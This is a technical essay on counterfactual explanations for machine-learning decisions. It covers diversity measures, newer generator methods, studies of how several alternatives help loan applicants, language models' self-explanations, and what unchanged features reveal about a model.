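One can measure diversity in the feature space by how far apart the counterfactuals' values are, as DiCE does, or by how many features differ between them. Diversity in criteria means that each counterfactual balances criteria such as closeness and sparsity differently. Diversity in actions means that the recipient would have to do different things. Two counterfactuals that change the same feature can still require different actions if one raises it and the other lowers it, as in the earlier example of body temperature.

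A set can be diverse in one of these senses and redundant in another. The table shows four sets for the loan applicant.

| Set | Determinant | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Income 56; years 7; debt 10 | 0.90 | Values, features and actions |
| Incomes of 56, 66 and 86 | 0.66 | Values only |
| Income 56; income 49.8 with years 4.6; income 47.8 with years 4.2 and debt 26 | 0.57 | The balance of closeness and sparsity, and some of the features |
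| Incomes of 56, 57 and 58 | 0.03 | Almost nothing |

Incomes of 56, 66 and 86 all amount to the advice to earn more, and the last two are of no use to an applicant who already knows that 56 is enough. Yet their determinant is higher than that of the third set, even though the third set at least shows the applicant that a smaller rise in income would be enough if combined with other changes. The distance term in DiCE's objective penalizes an income of 86, but a diversity score reported on its own does not.

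Of the 33 methods, 23 aim only for different values. Laugel and colleagues doubt that this meets any need of the person receiving the explanation, except as a rough substitute for different actions. They think it is more useful in debugging, when a developer wants to know where the boundary lies. They also argue that the recipient must be able to see the differences. An applicant can tell that one counterfactual changes one feature and another changes three, but can't tell that one lies in a denser region of the data. The argument is convincing for recourse, and it would favour Russell's prohibitions over DiCE's determinant, even though DiCE did better in the experiments, which mostly measured distances and counted differing features.

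Some methods have no mechanism for diversity and rely on randomness in the search, which may not produce different results. Most methods let the user choose the number of counterfactuals, but Laugel and colleagues note that a higher number often just adds redundant ones. In the loan case, with region fixed, only three features can each change the decision on their own, so a fourth counterfactual has to combine changes to several features or nearly copy one of the first three.

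### Newer methods and benchmarks

DiCE solves a new optimisation problem for each person. Several recent methods instead train a generator once and draw as many counterfactuals from it as needed. *DiCoFlex* (2025) does this with a normalizing flow, a type of neural network that turns random noise into samples from a learned distribution. It can produce several counterfactuals in one pass.

*CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) builds each counterfactual step by step. Its network picks a feature, picks a new value for it, and then either continues with another feature or stops. The training aims to make the probability of ending at a given counterfactual proportional to a reward, which is the product of scores for validity, closeness, plausibility and sparsity. Suppose the reward in the loan case were e to the power of minus the distance, and only the three single-feature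 routes were available. The network would then choose income 48 per cent of the time, years 32 per cent and debt 20 per cent. Routes with lower rewards are chosen less often but still appear. The user can block changes to particular features when sampling, without retraining the network.

This objective contains no diversity term, and sampling doesn't prevent near-copies, because an income of 57 gets almost the same reward as one of 56. Still, measured diversity was high. On German credit data, two of CounterFlowNet's counterfactuals for the same person differed in 41 per cent of features on average, compared with 15 per cent for a random-search version of DiCE.

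Sparsity explains part of that gap. Two counterfactuals that each change one feature can differ from each other in at most two, so a sparse method can't score highly on this measure. The DiCE version changed about 12 per cent of features, which limits the average difference to about 24 per cent. CounterFlowNet changed about 31 per cent, which raises the limit to about 62 per cent. Both methods reached roughly two thirds of their limits, so CounterFlowNet's sets were more diverse on this dataset mainly because it changed more features.

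DiCoFlex shows the same effect in an extreme form. In Furman and colleagues' tests on five other datasets, it had the highest diversity score every time, but it also changed between 94 and 97 per cent of the continuous features by more than a twentieth of their range. Its counterfactuals vary widely in their values, but because each one changes nearly every continuous feature, the set can't show the recipient several ways of getting the result that rely on changing different continuous features.

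CounterFlowNet's changes aren't always sensible either. For a 45-year-old applicant with a high credit risk, one counterfactual is 21 years old and has no open credit lines. The other is 56 and has been late with payments more often than the applicant. The two differ a great deal, but the applicant couldn't act on either now. Blocking decreases in age would have ruled out the first.

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes another approach, which pools counterfactuals from several good methods and keeps those on the Pareto front. If many remain, it selects the one closest to an ideal point that combines the best value on every criterion. The pooled counterfactuals vary in how well they meet each criterion, but the recipient receives just one, so the diversity serves only to improve the final choice.

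Benchmarks have focused less on sets. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, compared 14 methods on 18 datasets under the same conditions. No method was best on every measure. DiCE's counterfactuals were among the sparsest but were less plausible than those of methods that model the distribution of the data. The benchmark's main measures are validity, closeness, sparsity and plausibility. These apply to one counterfactual at a time, so a method would not score lower for returning ten copies of the same good counterfactual.

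### Counterfactuals written by language models

A language model can also write counterfactuals for its own predictions when a user asks what would have led to a different one. The model doesn't search for these counterfactuals, so its reply is only a statement about how it would behave, and may be wrong.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked such statements exactly in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They built three small datasets, each containing every combination of two to four features, such as all pairs of age and education level within a given range. They had seven language models make a prediction for every combination, which gave them each model's complete decision boundary. They then asked the model for a counterfactual for each prediction and tested it in a fresh conversation, so that the earlier answer could not influence the new one. Because they knew the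 whole boundary, they could also measure how much farther each counterfactual was from the original input than the nearest valid one.

When models were prompted only for a counterfactual, nearly all their replies were valid, but most changed the input much more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave only valid counterfactuals on all three datasets, but on the heart disease data they overshot the nearest one by half of the greatest possible distance on average. When the task was to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46 per cent of the time. That house has five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet, so the user learns almost nothing about where the boundary lies. Across all models and datasets, only 2.89 per cent of replies were a nearest counterfactual.

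The researchers then asked for the smallest possible change and explained how they would measure it. The share of exact hits rose to 14.9 per cent, but validity fell sharply, from an average of 97.14 per cent to 36.30 per cent on the income data. Most of the changes were now too small to alter the prediction, so a person who followed one of these recommendations would not have got the intended result.

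Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the failed counterfactuals. In a test with Llama 3.3 70B, they reworded the prediction prompt 50 times, and 91.4 per cent of the failed counterfactuals failed under every wording, so an unstable boundary was not the main problem. Arithmetic was not the main problem either, at least for the reasoning models, which could nearly always pick the closest of four candidates. The researchers also read 30 of one model's reasoning traces and found no attempt to predict its own answer. The traces often referred to the classifier as if it were another system. Explicit instructions to make such predictions raised validity only from 21.44 to 23.34 per cent.

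These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, provide some evidence that size helps. They tested ten open-weight models from two older families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another, then edited the text to reverse their own answer. The share of edits that succeeded rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. On film reviews, it was 4 per cent for the smallest Llama model and 89 per cent for the largest.

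Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance. The two results are compatible because the tasks require different levels of precision. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" moves a review well past the decision boundary, while a minimal change in age or blood pressure has to go just beyond it. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text remained, but they could not tell how much further than necessary an edit went, because nobody can search every possible review for the nearest counterfactual.

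There was a similar trade-off between small edits and valid ones when the model first listed the words responsible for its verdict and then changed only some of those. The edits were usually smaller and matched human judgements of the important words more closely, but fewer of them tended to be valid. An explanation that looks more careful can therefore be less accurate about the model. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, the success rate was 83 per cent with the list and 94 per cent without it.

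Both studies requested one counterfactual per input, so they don't show how much several would differ. Anyone who wants a set from a language model can at least test each counterfactual in a fresh conversation and discard the ones that fail. The remaining counterfactuals are valid but may still be far from the boundary. They may also be too similar, since a model that returns the largest house for almost any starting point may not give a very different second answer.

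## Whether several alternatives help the people who receive them

Suppose the applicant in the loan case looks after a sick parent and can't work more hours. The nearest counterfactual, an income of 56, is no use to them. The lender doesn't know this, because its form has no question about family. It also doesn't know that the applicant owns a plot of land worth €20,000, just enough to bring the debt down from 30 to 10. If the lender gives only the income counterfactual, the applicant may well give up, but if it also gives the one with a debt of 10, they can sell the land and reapply.

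### The argument for more than one route

The case for showing several counterfactuals goes as follows:

1. The provider doesn't know which changes the recipient is able to make.
2. The route that looks shortest to the provider may therefore be closed to this recipient.
3. A different route may be open.
4. The recipient will recognise an open route on seeing it, but might not find it unaided.
5. Reading a few extra routes costs the recipient less than missing the open one.

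Lenders seldom know which changes an applicant can make. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) gives the example of someone who can't take extra shifts because of childcare but could use less of their credit limit by paying for some purchases with a debit card.

A second route adds more when it is open to people who cannot follow the first. Suppose 40 per cent of refused applicants could raise their income enough and 40 per cent could repay enough debt. If the two abilities are unrelated, 64 per cent could follow at least one route. If nobody can do both, the figure is 80 per cent. If the same people can do both, it stays at 40 per cent. The argument for offering several routes therefore supports only routes that require different actions.

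Whether people recognise the open route, and how much the extra reading costs them, are questions for experiments.

### Acting, contesting and understanding

Besides improving the chance of acting successfully, extra routes can help someone contest a decision. If an applicant owes 10 but the lender has mistakenly recorded 30, the applicant could notice the mistake from the debt route, which shows the recorded debt next to the debt that would have been enough, but not from the income route. They would then only need to get the record corrected, without changing their actual income or debt. An infeasible route may be just as useful for this purpose, so a lender that removes such routes to help people act also makes errors harder to spot.

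A third possible benefit is a better understanding of the model. From the three single-feature routes, the applicant can work out that 16 more in income, four more years in the job and 20 less in debt are worth the same to the lender. The applicant might also guess that half of one change and half of another would be enough. That is true of this formula but might not be with a curved decision boundary.

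The experiments below measure people's actions and understanding. None of them tests whether people find errors or contest decisions more successfully when they receive several alternatives, so only reasoning supports offering several for that purpose. Upadhyay and colleagues explicitly leave contesting aside.

### Three experiments on reapplying

Upadhyay and colleagues asked online participants to act as career counsellors for students who had been turned down for an internship. Each student had between zero and five stars in each of four skills. The participant saw an explanation of the refusal and then chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable. Each course added one star. The plan had to get the student accepted as early as possible, because the students were short of money and risked eviction. A successful plan earned the participant a bonus of five cents if it took two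 semesters and one cent if it took three.

A logistic regression made the decisions, and any of seven combinations of courses would have reversed each refusal. The model did not use the timetable or the threat of eviction. The researchers varied the timetable so that following the explanation took either two semesters or three. When it took three, a two-semester plan still existed, but the participant had to find it.

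In each experiment, participants used two kinds of explanation. One was always a ranked list of the three most important skills, similar to the "reason codes" that credit scorers already use. In the first experiment the other was the nearest counterfactual, in the second a bar chart of how much each skill counted, and in the third two counterfactuals side by side. The analyses covered 100, 100 and 102 people respectively. The third experiment also included timetables that suited only one of the two counterfactuals.

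| Experiment and explanation | Accepted | Semesters, explanation fits timetable | Semesters, one of two routes fits | Semesters, explanation doesn't fit | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | – | 2.90 | 74% |
| 1: ranked list | 77.2% | 2.08 | – | 2.47 | 26% |
| 2: bar chart | 81.0% | 2.09 | – | 2.62 | 76% |
| 2: ranked list | 79.2% | 2.06 | – | 2.52 | 24% |
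| 3: two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.13 | 2.95 | 75% |
| 3: ranked list | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.34 | 2.36 | 25% |

A single counterfactual did not significantly raise the acceptance rate over the ranked list. It led to slightly earlier acceptance when it suited the timetable and much later acceptance when it didn't. The bar chart brought no improvement, and when the top skill was available only late, it led to slightly later acceptance than the list. Some participants seem to have been so impressed by the longest bar that they waited for that skill's course.

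Two counterfactuals raised acceptance by almost 16 percentage points over the list. When one of them suited the timetable, participants mostly chose it, and their students got in earlier than with the list. This supports the argument for several routes in the situation it describes, where one route is closed or slow and another is open.

When neither route suited the timetable, the result reversed. Accepted plans took either two or three semesters, so an average of 2.95 means that roughly 95 per cent took three, compared with about 36 per cent for the ranked list. Participants copied one of the two routes although a faster plan existed. One explained that the student would be risking eviction whatever they chose.

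This looks like fixation, in which people treat the listed routes as the only ones, but caution may explain part of it. Copying a counterfactual was certain to work, while a faster plan might fail. Going by the bonus alone, the faster plan was worth trying if its chance of success was above one in five, but someone who took the story seriously might have preferred a guaranteed place. The semester averages also leave out failed plans. The ranked list got students in sooner when it worked, but it failed more often.

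Upadhyay and colleagues give most weight to the timetables that didn't fit, because no algorithm can know everything that matters in a person's life. They conclude that researchers should look beyond counterfactuals, and that those who keep using them should focus on showing several. The first conclusion seems a little strong, because one of the routes will sometimes fit. When one did in the experiments, two counterfactuals did better than the list on both measures. Still, with the invented figures above, 36 per cent of applicants could take neither of two unrelated routes. A lender could add a ranked list to the counterfactuals, or a sentence saying that other combinations would work too. The experiments tested neither remedy.

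The experiments also did not test two counterfactuals against one. Between experiments, the counterfactuals' advantage over the ranked list grew from 1.3 to 15.8 points, which suggests that the second counterfactual helped. But the participants and some of the timetables were different, and about a third of the growth came from worse results with the ranked list. The participants were also planning for invented students, with a simple model. Someone who has just lost a real opportunity may behave differently.

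Preferences are a poor guide to whether an explanation helps. About three quarters of participants in every experiment preferred the more detailed explanation, even when it was the bar chart, which never did significantly better than the list. Participants who liked counterfactuals praised the exact numbers, while those who preferred the list often said it left them more freedom.

### Understanding and overload

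*Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry* (2023) explains that a varied set of counterfactuals lets people choose what suits them, but is likely to overwhelm them without some way to filter out redundant explanations. Two experiments compared giving people one counterfactual with giving them several, and the results seem at first to conflict on how serious this problem is.

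Tompkins, Singh and Miller (2022), in *The Effect of Diversity in Counterfactual Machine Learning Explanations*, used the FICO credit data and Russell's method. They analysed answers from 208 people recruited online. Each person studied eight loan applicants with the model's decisions and with zero, one, two, four or eight counterfactuals per applicant. Participants then saw eight new applicants without decisions or explanations, predicted the model's decision for each, and picked the features that mattered most for changing it. They got a higher feature score for picking features with large weights in the model.

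| Counterfactuals per applicant | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions out of 8 | 5.64 | 5.60 | 6.14 | 5.63 | 5.50 |
| Feature score | 2.39 | 3.74 | 3.89 | 3.08 | 2.35 |

The differences in predictions were not statistically significant. People shown one or two counterfactuals had higher feature scores than those shown none, and people shown two scored higher than those shown four. People shown eight did no better than those shown none. Tompkins and colleagues conclude in their abstract that two counterfactuals improved understanding more than one, but their pairwise test found no significant difference between one and two. Among people shown eight, 61 per cent wanted fewer.

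The researchers also varied diversity, measured as the share of changed features that only one counterfactual in the set changes. Diversity had no effect on either score or on trust in the model. This counts against the idea that a diverse set teaches people how a model works, but not against the idea that it helps them act, since the participants had no circumstances of their own to change. Tompkins and colleagues make the same reservation, noting that if a set is small or too uniform, every option in it may be infeasible.

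A laboratory study in Paris gave a more favourable result for large sets. Bove (2023), in *Designing and evaluating explanation user interfaces for complex Machine Learning systems*, analysed data from 109 people with little knowledge of AI or finance. They read about Swann, a fictional graphic designer whose loan application had failed. One group saw a single counterfactual. A second group saw 23 counterfactuals in a grid of cards. DiCE had generated these, and each changed at most two features. A third group saw the same 23 with tools for comparing them, including filters and a rating of how feasible each change was.

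On seven questions about the explanation, the group with one counterfactual averaged 4.16 correct answers, the group with the plain grid 5.14 and the group with comparison tools 5.0. Both groups with several counterfactuals scored significantly higher than the group with one. Average satisfaction was 2.1, 2.5 and 2.9 respectively, and only the group with comparison tools was significantly more satisfied than the group with one counterfactual. According to the abstract of *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* (2023), the published paper on this study, having several counterfactuals also improved satisfaction, but the figures support this only for the version with comparison tools.

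Showing people 23 counterfactuals helped in Paris, while showing them eight was nearly useless online. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. Bove's participants answered questions about one application with the explanation in front of them. The people who saw eight counterfactuals per applicant had to study 64 in total, in a table with 23 features, and then apply what they had learned to new cases without help. A large set may be manageable when people only need to look something up, but too much to learn a general pattern from. A refused applicant is in a position closer to that of Bove's participants, with one application to understand and time to reread the letter.

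When asked to explain the refusal, 21 of the 35 Paris participants with one counterfactual added theories of their own, such as the lack of a savings account or a stable job. Fewer did so with the plain grid (15) or with the comparison tools (11), so people may guess less when they see more counterfactuals. But 17 people in each of these two groups complained about complexity, compared with 9 in the group with one counterfactual. One participant found the cards "a bit scattered all over the interface". The comparison tools seemed to help people choose, since 10 participants who had them picked out the most feasible changes, compared with 4 who had the plain grid.

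Fifteen people with large sets also combined separate counterfactuals. One thought the best way to get the loan was to borrow less, find a new position and wait ten years, three changes that came from different cards. In the loan case, someone who followed all three routes would make three large changes when one would do, and would score 38 when 22 is enough. With other models, two changes that each work alone may even fail in combination. Printing "or" in large letters between the routes might prevent some of these mistakes.

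Bove notes that DiCE did not suit the random forest model used and made some strange suggestions, including a huge change in the loan amount. Some of the dissatisfaction may therefore have been with the quality of the counterfactuals rather than their number.

### Ranges instead of a list

A provider can also describe many counterfactuals at once by giving a range for each feature. In the loan case, the lender could promise approval for any income from 56 to 70, with three to five years in the job and a debt of 25 to 30. Even the worst combination in these ranges scores 22.

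In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compared such ranges with single counterfactuals in a loan scenario with 252 participants. Each person saw one type, shown as a table, text or marks on number lines. They answered twelve questions about which change would probably bring approval, whether an altered application would pass, and which feature of an approved application could change the least without losing approval. People with ranges averaged 9.24 correct answers, compared with 5.46 for people with single counterfactuals. They were also more confident, and confidence correlated with accuracy. The format made no detectable difference to understanding, though people took about six minutes with number lines and about eight with text.

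The open answers suggest why ranges did so well. Of the 125 people given single points, 45 judged an application by how close it seemed to the counterfactual, which is unreliable because a close application can lie on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Of the 127 given ranges, 59 checked whether the values fell inside them. The questions favoured ranges to some extent, since this check often gave the answer directly. Still, a real applicant has to do the same check, and also needs to know how far their savings or debts can change before the lender looks again.

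A later study found a smaller advantage. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, had 236 people estimate house prices with help from an AI system. Each person received no explanation, a list of how important each feature was, a single counterfactual or a range. Only the people given ranges estimated prices significantly better and relied on the system significantly more often than those given no explanation. But the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, so the data do not support the claim that ranges are superior to single counterfactuals. When participants later had to predict the system's output for new houses, none of the three kinds gave a detectable benefit.

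A range can't replace a second route. The range above doesn't help the applicant who can't earn more, because every point in it requires an income of at least 56. Applicants could also fixate on the range and overlook options outside it, such as an income of 50 with a debt of 22.5, which would also get them the loan.

### Letting the recipient choose

Another way to avoid overload is to ask people what they can change, which the provider otherwise doesn't know, and to generate counterfactuals accordingly. In the loan case, the applicant would tick a box to mark income as fixed, and the program would return the years route and the debt route.

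The evidence on such tools is mixed. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) gave 64 non-experts one of three interfaces. One fixed the settings for generating counterfactuals, one varied them at random, and one let participants weight or exclude features. All participants could generate new sets as often as they liked. Control did not improve measured understanding or satisfaction, and the participants who had it reported the most mental effort and frustration. Kölmel and colleagues also cite an experiment by Suffian and colleagues (2025) in which counterfactuals that took account of users' feedback led to better understanding, satisfaction and trust than those that didn't.

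Kölmel and colleagues gave all three groups equivalent information, so their result suggests that control itself does little for understanding. But their participants were studying a model and had no decision to make. A person who knows that their income can't rise has an obvious reason to exclude income changes, unlike someone exploring an unfamiliar dataset. It is still unknown whether control helps people find changes they can make.

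### Changes that interfere, and routes that expire

Every route in a set shares two weaknesses already described: changing one feature may change others, and the lender may replace its model.

In the loan case, many people would raise their income by changing employer. That resets the years in the job to zero and lowers the score by 6 points. An income of 56 would then give a score of 16, and the applicant would need an income of 68. A longer list does not correct such errors, but it may help the applicant notice them. Someone who sees income and years in the job listed as separate routes at least learns that the lender considers both, and is better placed to see the problem with changing jobs.

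Expiry is harder to deal with. If the lender switches to the second model introduced earlier, only the years route still works. The applicant can't know this in advance, and that route is also the slowest, which gives the lender the most time to change the model again. Having seen several routes does give the applicant a fallback. An applicant who has repaid the debt would be one point short under the new model, and could make this up with 2.5 more in income. But a promise from the lender to honour the stated terms until a given date would help more than a fourth or fifth route.

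### How many to show

No study has established a best number of alternatives. Upadhyay and colleagues used two because applicants could use a large set to reconstruct the decision rule, which lenders want to keep secret, not because two had proved best for readers. In Tompkins and colleagues' study, two scored highest, but one did about as well, four did worse than two, and eight did no better than none. Bove found 23 better than one for reading a single explanation, and suggests repeating the experiment with fewer.

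For a refused applicant, this supports starting with two routes that require different actions. Three would also be reasonable in the loan case, where each route changes one feature and fits into a short sentence, but neither Upadhyay and colleagues nor Tompkins and colleagues tested three. It is probably also better to count the feature changes than the counterfactuals. Three routes with one change each are easier to take in than two of Russell's longer entries, which changed as many as 13 features.

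Someone who only wants to check for errors would do better with a copy of the data the lender used. The loan applicant's copy would have five values, including region and weekday, which appear in none of the three routes.

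## What can be inferred from an unchanged feature

An applicant who compares those five values with the three routes will notice that region and weekday never change, and may conclude that the lender ignores both. The reasoning would be:

1. No counterfactual shown changes this feature.
2. Therefore, changing this feature would not alter the output.

The conclusion is true for the weekday, but region is worth 3 points. Moving to region 1 would not be enough for approval on its own, though it would lower the income needed from 56 to 50.

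The income route alone is an even more direct counterexample to the argument. It leaves years in the job and debt unchanged, but either seven years in the job or a debt of 10 would also have brought approval. An applicant who saw only this route and reasoned the same way would be wrong about both features.

The argument fails because its conclusion is about inputs where the feature has a new value, and the applicant has seen none of those. A counterfactual proves that one altered input gets a different output, but it doesn't rule out that other altered inputs do too. The original application and the three counterfactuals all have region 0, so their scores would be the same if the weight of region were 0, 3 or −50.

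Concluding from an unchanged feature that changing it could not alter the output requires assuming that, if it could, at least one of the counterfactuals shown would have changed it. Whether this holds depends on how the search works and which features the provider allowed it to change, and the applicant usually knows neither. This is why Wachter and colleagues warn that an unchanged protected attribute may still matter, because counterfactuals describe only some of the ways a decision depends on the facts.

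This mistake can lead to a rejected loan application. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the bank, who is told that she would have been approved with a balance of $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. The counterfactual left her age and income unchanged, so her plan works only if the model would also approve her at 34 with the higher income. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, might reject her because its decision boundary can be jagged.

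### "Unchanged" as "not the cheapest"

For a linear model, one can work out exactly why most features stay the same. Suppose the applicant lacks g points. Write wₖ for the weight of feature k and uₖ for the size of its change in MADs, so that the distance is the sum of the uₖ. Each feature then adds at most |wₖ| × MADₖ × uₖ points. If M is the largest value of |wₖ| × MADₖ among the features that are free to change, then

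g ≤ Σₖ |wₖ| × MADₖ × uₖ ≤ M × Σₖ uₖ

The distance is therefore at least g ÷ M. It equals g ÷ M only if the whole change is made to a feature whose product equals M, or is split among several such features if there is a tie.

In the loan case, these products are the 5, 4 and 3.2 points per unit of distance worked out earlier for income, years in the job and debt, so only a change in income achieves the minimum distance of 1.6. Years and debt stay the same only because changing them gains fewer points per unit of distance. This is true of years even though it has a larger weight than income.

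The nearest counterfactual puts the whole change on one feature. If the MAD of years were 2.4, its product would be 4.8 and years would still be unchanged. At 2.6, the product would be 5.2 and the whole change would move from income to years. A feature whose product is just below the largest is therefore left unchanged, just like a feature with a weight of zero. In a linear model with 23 numerical features and no limits on their values, the nearest counterfactual would normally leave 22 unchanged, even if the model used all of them.

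If a limit on one feature's values stops it from supplying all the points needed, the counterfactual also changes the next most efficient feature. If the lender did not allow incomes above 50 in its counterfactuals, income could supply only 5 of the 8 points. Another 1.5 years in the job would supply the remaining 3, and debt would still be unchanged.

With squared distances, the inference works much better. If the lender squares each scaled change before adding, the change in each feature is proportional to wₖ × MADₖ². Every numerical feature with a non-zero weight then moves at least a little, as in the earlier three-feature counterfactual. A numerical feature that stayed exactly the same, with no limit holding it there, would have a weight of zero. Adding up absolute changes removes this information in return for a shorter explanation. (The guarantee applies only to linear models, and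 it disappears if the program afterwards resets small changes to zero, as DiCE does.)

### Locked features, rare categories and short searches

A provider may also have declared the feature immutable, so that the search could not change it. The three routes in the loan case came from a search with region left at 0. Locking features such as age, race and birthplace keeps out useless advice, but these are often the ones that someone checking for discrimination most wants to know about. (A lender could also lock a feature on purpose to conceal its effect.)

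Unlocking region would not necessarily help, because a change to a rare category adds a lot of distance. Russell scales two-valued features by their standard deviation, which is small when nearly everyone has the same value. A change of region would add about 1.35 units of distance if past applicants were evenly split, 1.56 if a quarter of them lived in region 1, and 2.8 if only 6 per cent did. The lender's formula gives region the same 3 points in each case. The smaller the group, the less likely it is that counterfactuals will show how the model treats it.

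The search may also stop before it reaches the feature. Suppose a quarter of past applicants live in region 1 and the lender runs Russell's procedure with region unlocked. The first three rounds return the income, years and debt routes as before, because region adds only about 1.9 points per unit of distance, less than any of the others. With all three changes forbidden, region is the only useful feature left, but changing it gives a score of only 17. The procedure then drops its last prohibition, finds the debt route again and stops. Region stays at 0 in every counterfactual, even though it was free to change and the search was designed for diversity.

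### Five law students

Wachter and colleagues' network provides a real example, because it predicted five law students' grades using race as one of its inputs. Russell later explained a logistic regression's predictions for the same five students, assuming that the law school would reject anyone with a below-average prediction. The table shows both sets of results, and those for the network use the MAD-weighted sum.

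| Student | Race | GPA | Exam | Network: change to reach the average | Logistic regression: changes that reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | 3.1 | 39.0 | Exam 34.0 | Exam 33.9; or GPA 2.5; or race black |
| 2 | White | 3.7 | 48.0 | Exam 32.4 | Exam 32.3; or race black |
| 3 | Black | 3.3 | 28.0 | Exam 33.5 and race white | Exam 31.6 and race white |
| 4 | Black | 2.4 | 28.5 | Exam 35.8 and race white | Exam 38.8 and race white |
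| 5 | White | 2.7 | 18.3 | Exam 34.9 | Exam 36.4 |

The network's counterfactuals changed race for both black students and for none of the three white students. Wachter and colleagues found the same pattern with all three distance measures they tried. A white student who saw only their own counterfactual might have concluded that race did not affect the network's prediction.

Russell's results show how wrong that inference could be. Students 1 and 2 had above-average predictions, but changing only their race would have made both predictions below average. Student 2 had the highest GPA and exam score of the five students.

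Because the models differ, this doesn't prove that race alone would have had the same effect in the network. But the network's first results show that it did use race for white students. Wachter and colleagues first treated race as an ordinary number, 0 for white and 1 for black. With plain squared distance, the search changed race for all five students, including to 0.3 for student 1 and 0.9 for student 2. Since such values are meaningless, the researchers then ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with race fixed at 1, and kept the nearer result. This made the counterfactuals sensible but removed the sign that race mattered for students 1 and 2.

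Russell attributes the missing race changes to the data. Only 6 per cent of the students identified as black, so a change of race carried a much heavier penalty than a change in the exam score. The target may also have contributed. Wachter and colleagues wanted a prediction of exactly average, while Russell only required the result to reverse. If a change of race would have taken a white student below average, the search by Wachter and colleagues would have needed a second change to bring the prediction back up.

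Student 5's race stayed the same in both studies for a different reason. This student needed a higher prediction, and "white" already gave a higher prediction than "black". When the network's search used plain squared distance and could still choose meaningless values, it moved race to −1.0, past white in the direction away from black. The unchanged race in the final counterfactual therefore reflects an advantage that student 5 already had. In Russell's logistic regression, race shifts the score in the same direction for everyone, so a black student with the same GPA would have needed an exam score above 36.4.

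GPA is also unchanged for student 5, although Russell's model used it, as student 1's list shows. After ruling out further changes to the exam score, his procedure would have found a counterfactual that changed GPA if one had existed. It found none, so no permitted GPA would have been enough without a better exam score.

The same reasoning applies to the lists for students 3 and 4. Each has only one entry, which means that the procedure could not forbid either change without making the problem unsolvable. As long as the record listed the student as "black", no permitted combination of GPA and exam score would have produced an above-average prediction.

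Russell adds that if the model had been slightly less biased, Wachter and colleagues' method might never have revealed the bias for anyone, because altering the exam score would always have been a smaller change. Wachter and colleagues themselves doubt that explanations of individual decisions are the right tool for finding systematic bias, and think large-scale statistical analysis would probably work better.

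### What a changed feature proves

Inferring that a changed feature matters is safer than inferring that an unchanged one doesn't. Wachter and colleagues accept the first inference for the distance measures they use. On their view, if a counterfactual changes someone's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race. But the inference holds only if the counterfactual makes no unnecessary changes. Suppose a counterfactual raises the applicant's income to 56 and also moves the application from Monday to Thursday. The lender would approve the application, but the weekday would not affect the decision.

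A changed feature in a counterfactual shows that the model uses that feature only if the change cannot be dropped. The test is to restore the feature to its original value, keep the other changes and run the model again. If the output changes back, two inputs that differ only in this feature have different outputs, which proves that the model uses it. For example, an income of 50 in region 1 gives a score of 22 and an approval. Restoring region 0 lowers the score to 19 and gives a refusal, so the model uses region. In the other example, restoring Monday leaves the score at 22, so that counterfactual is not evidence that the model uses the weekday.

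Being able to drop a change without losing the approval doesn't prove that the feature is irrelevant. For example, changing income to 56 and time in the job to seven years gives a score of 30. Either change could be dropped on its own without losing the approval, even though both features count. The provider would have to drop one change and then test again whether the other is needed.

An exactly nearest counterfactual meets the condition automatically. Every change adds to the distance, so dropping an unnecessary one would produce a nearer counterfactual, and none exists. The heuristic searches that most methods use don't guarantee this, and rewarding diversity can favor changes that the new output doesn't need. When a method changes nearly every continuous feature, as DiCoFlex did in the tests described earlier, the list of changes shows very little about which ones matter.

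Even a necessary change doesn't show how much a feature matters. According to *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (2023), a list of the values to change doesn't show which are more important. In the counterfactual with region 1 and an income of 50, income supplies 5 of the 8 missing points and region supplies the other 3, but the applicant can't see this from the two changes.

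As with any counterfactual, the proof applies only to the model. A model's dependence on race does not by itself establish illegal discrimination because, as Wachter and colleagues note, mitigating factors may justify using the attribute.

### When an unchanged feature is some evidence

If twenty varied counterfactuals all leave region at 0, that is some evidence that region doesn't matter, but only to the extent that the search would have changed region if it mattered.

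Suppose someone initially thinks the model is equally likely to use a feature or ignore it, and the search never changes a feature that the model ignores. If the search had a 90 per cent chance of changing the feature when the model uses it, seeing it unchanged raises the probability that the model ignores it from 50 to 91 per cent. If the chance was only 10 per cent, the probability rises to 53 per cent. If the provider locked the feature, the search could not change it, and the probability stays at 50 per cent however many counterfactuals the set contains.

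Wachter and colleagues' statement that an unchanged attribute cannot be evidence of irrelevance is therefore a little too strong as a general rule, but it is nearly true for a single nearest counterfactual or for a set from an unknown search. Diversity helps only if it makes the search more likely to change the feature in question. DiCE's diversity term, for instance, rewards distance between the counterfactuals, which can come from changes in income, years and debt while region stays the same.

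A search aimed at one feature would provide much better evidence. The provider could unlock the feature and make changes to it free of charge. In the loan case, with region free, the nearest counterfactual becomes region 1 with an income of 50, and the distance falls from 1.6 to 1.0. With the weekday free, the distance stays at 1.6. (One has to compare the distances, because a search may change a free feature for no reason.)

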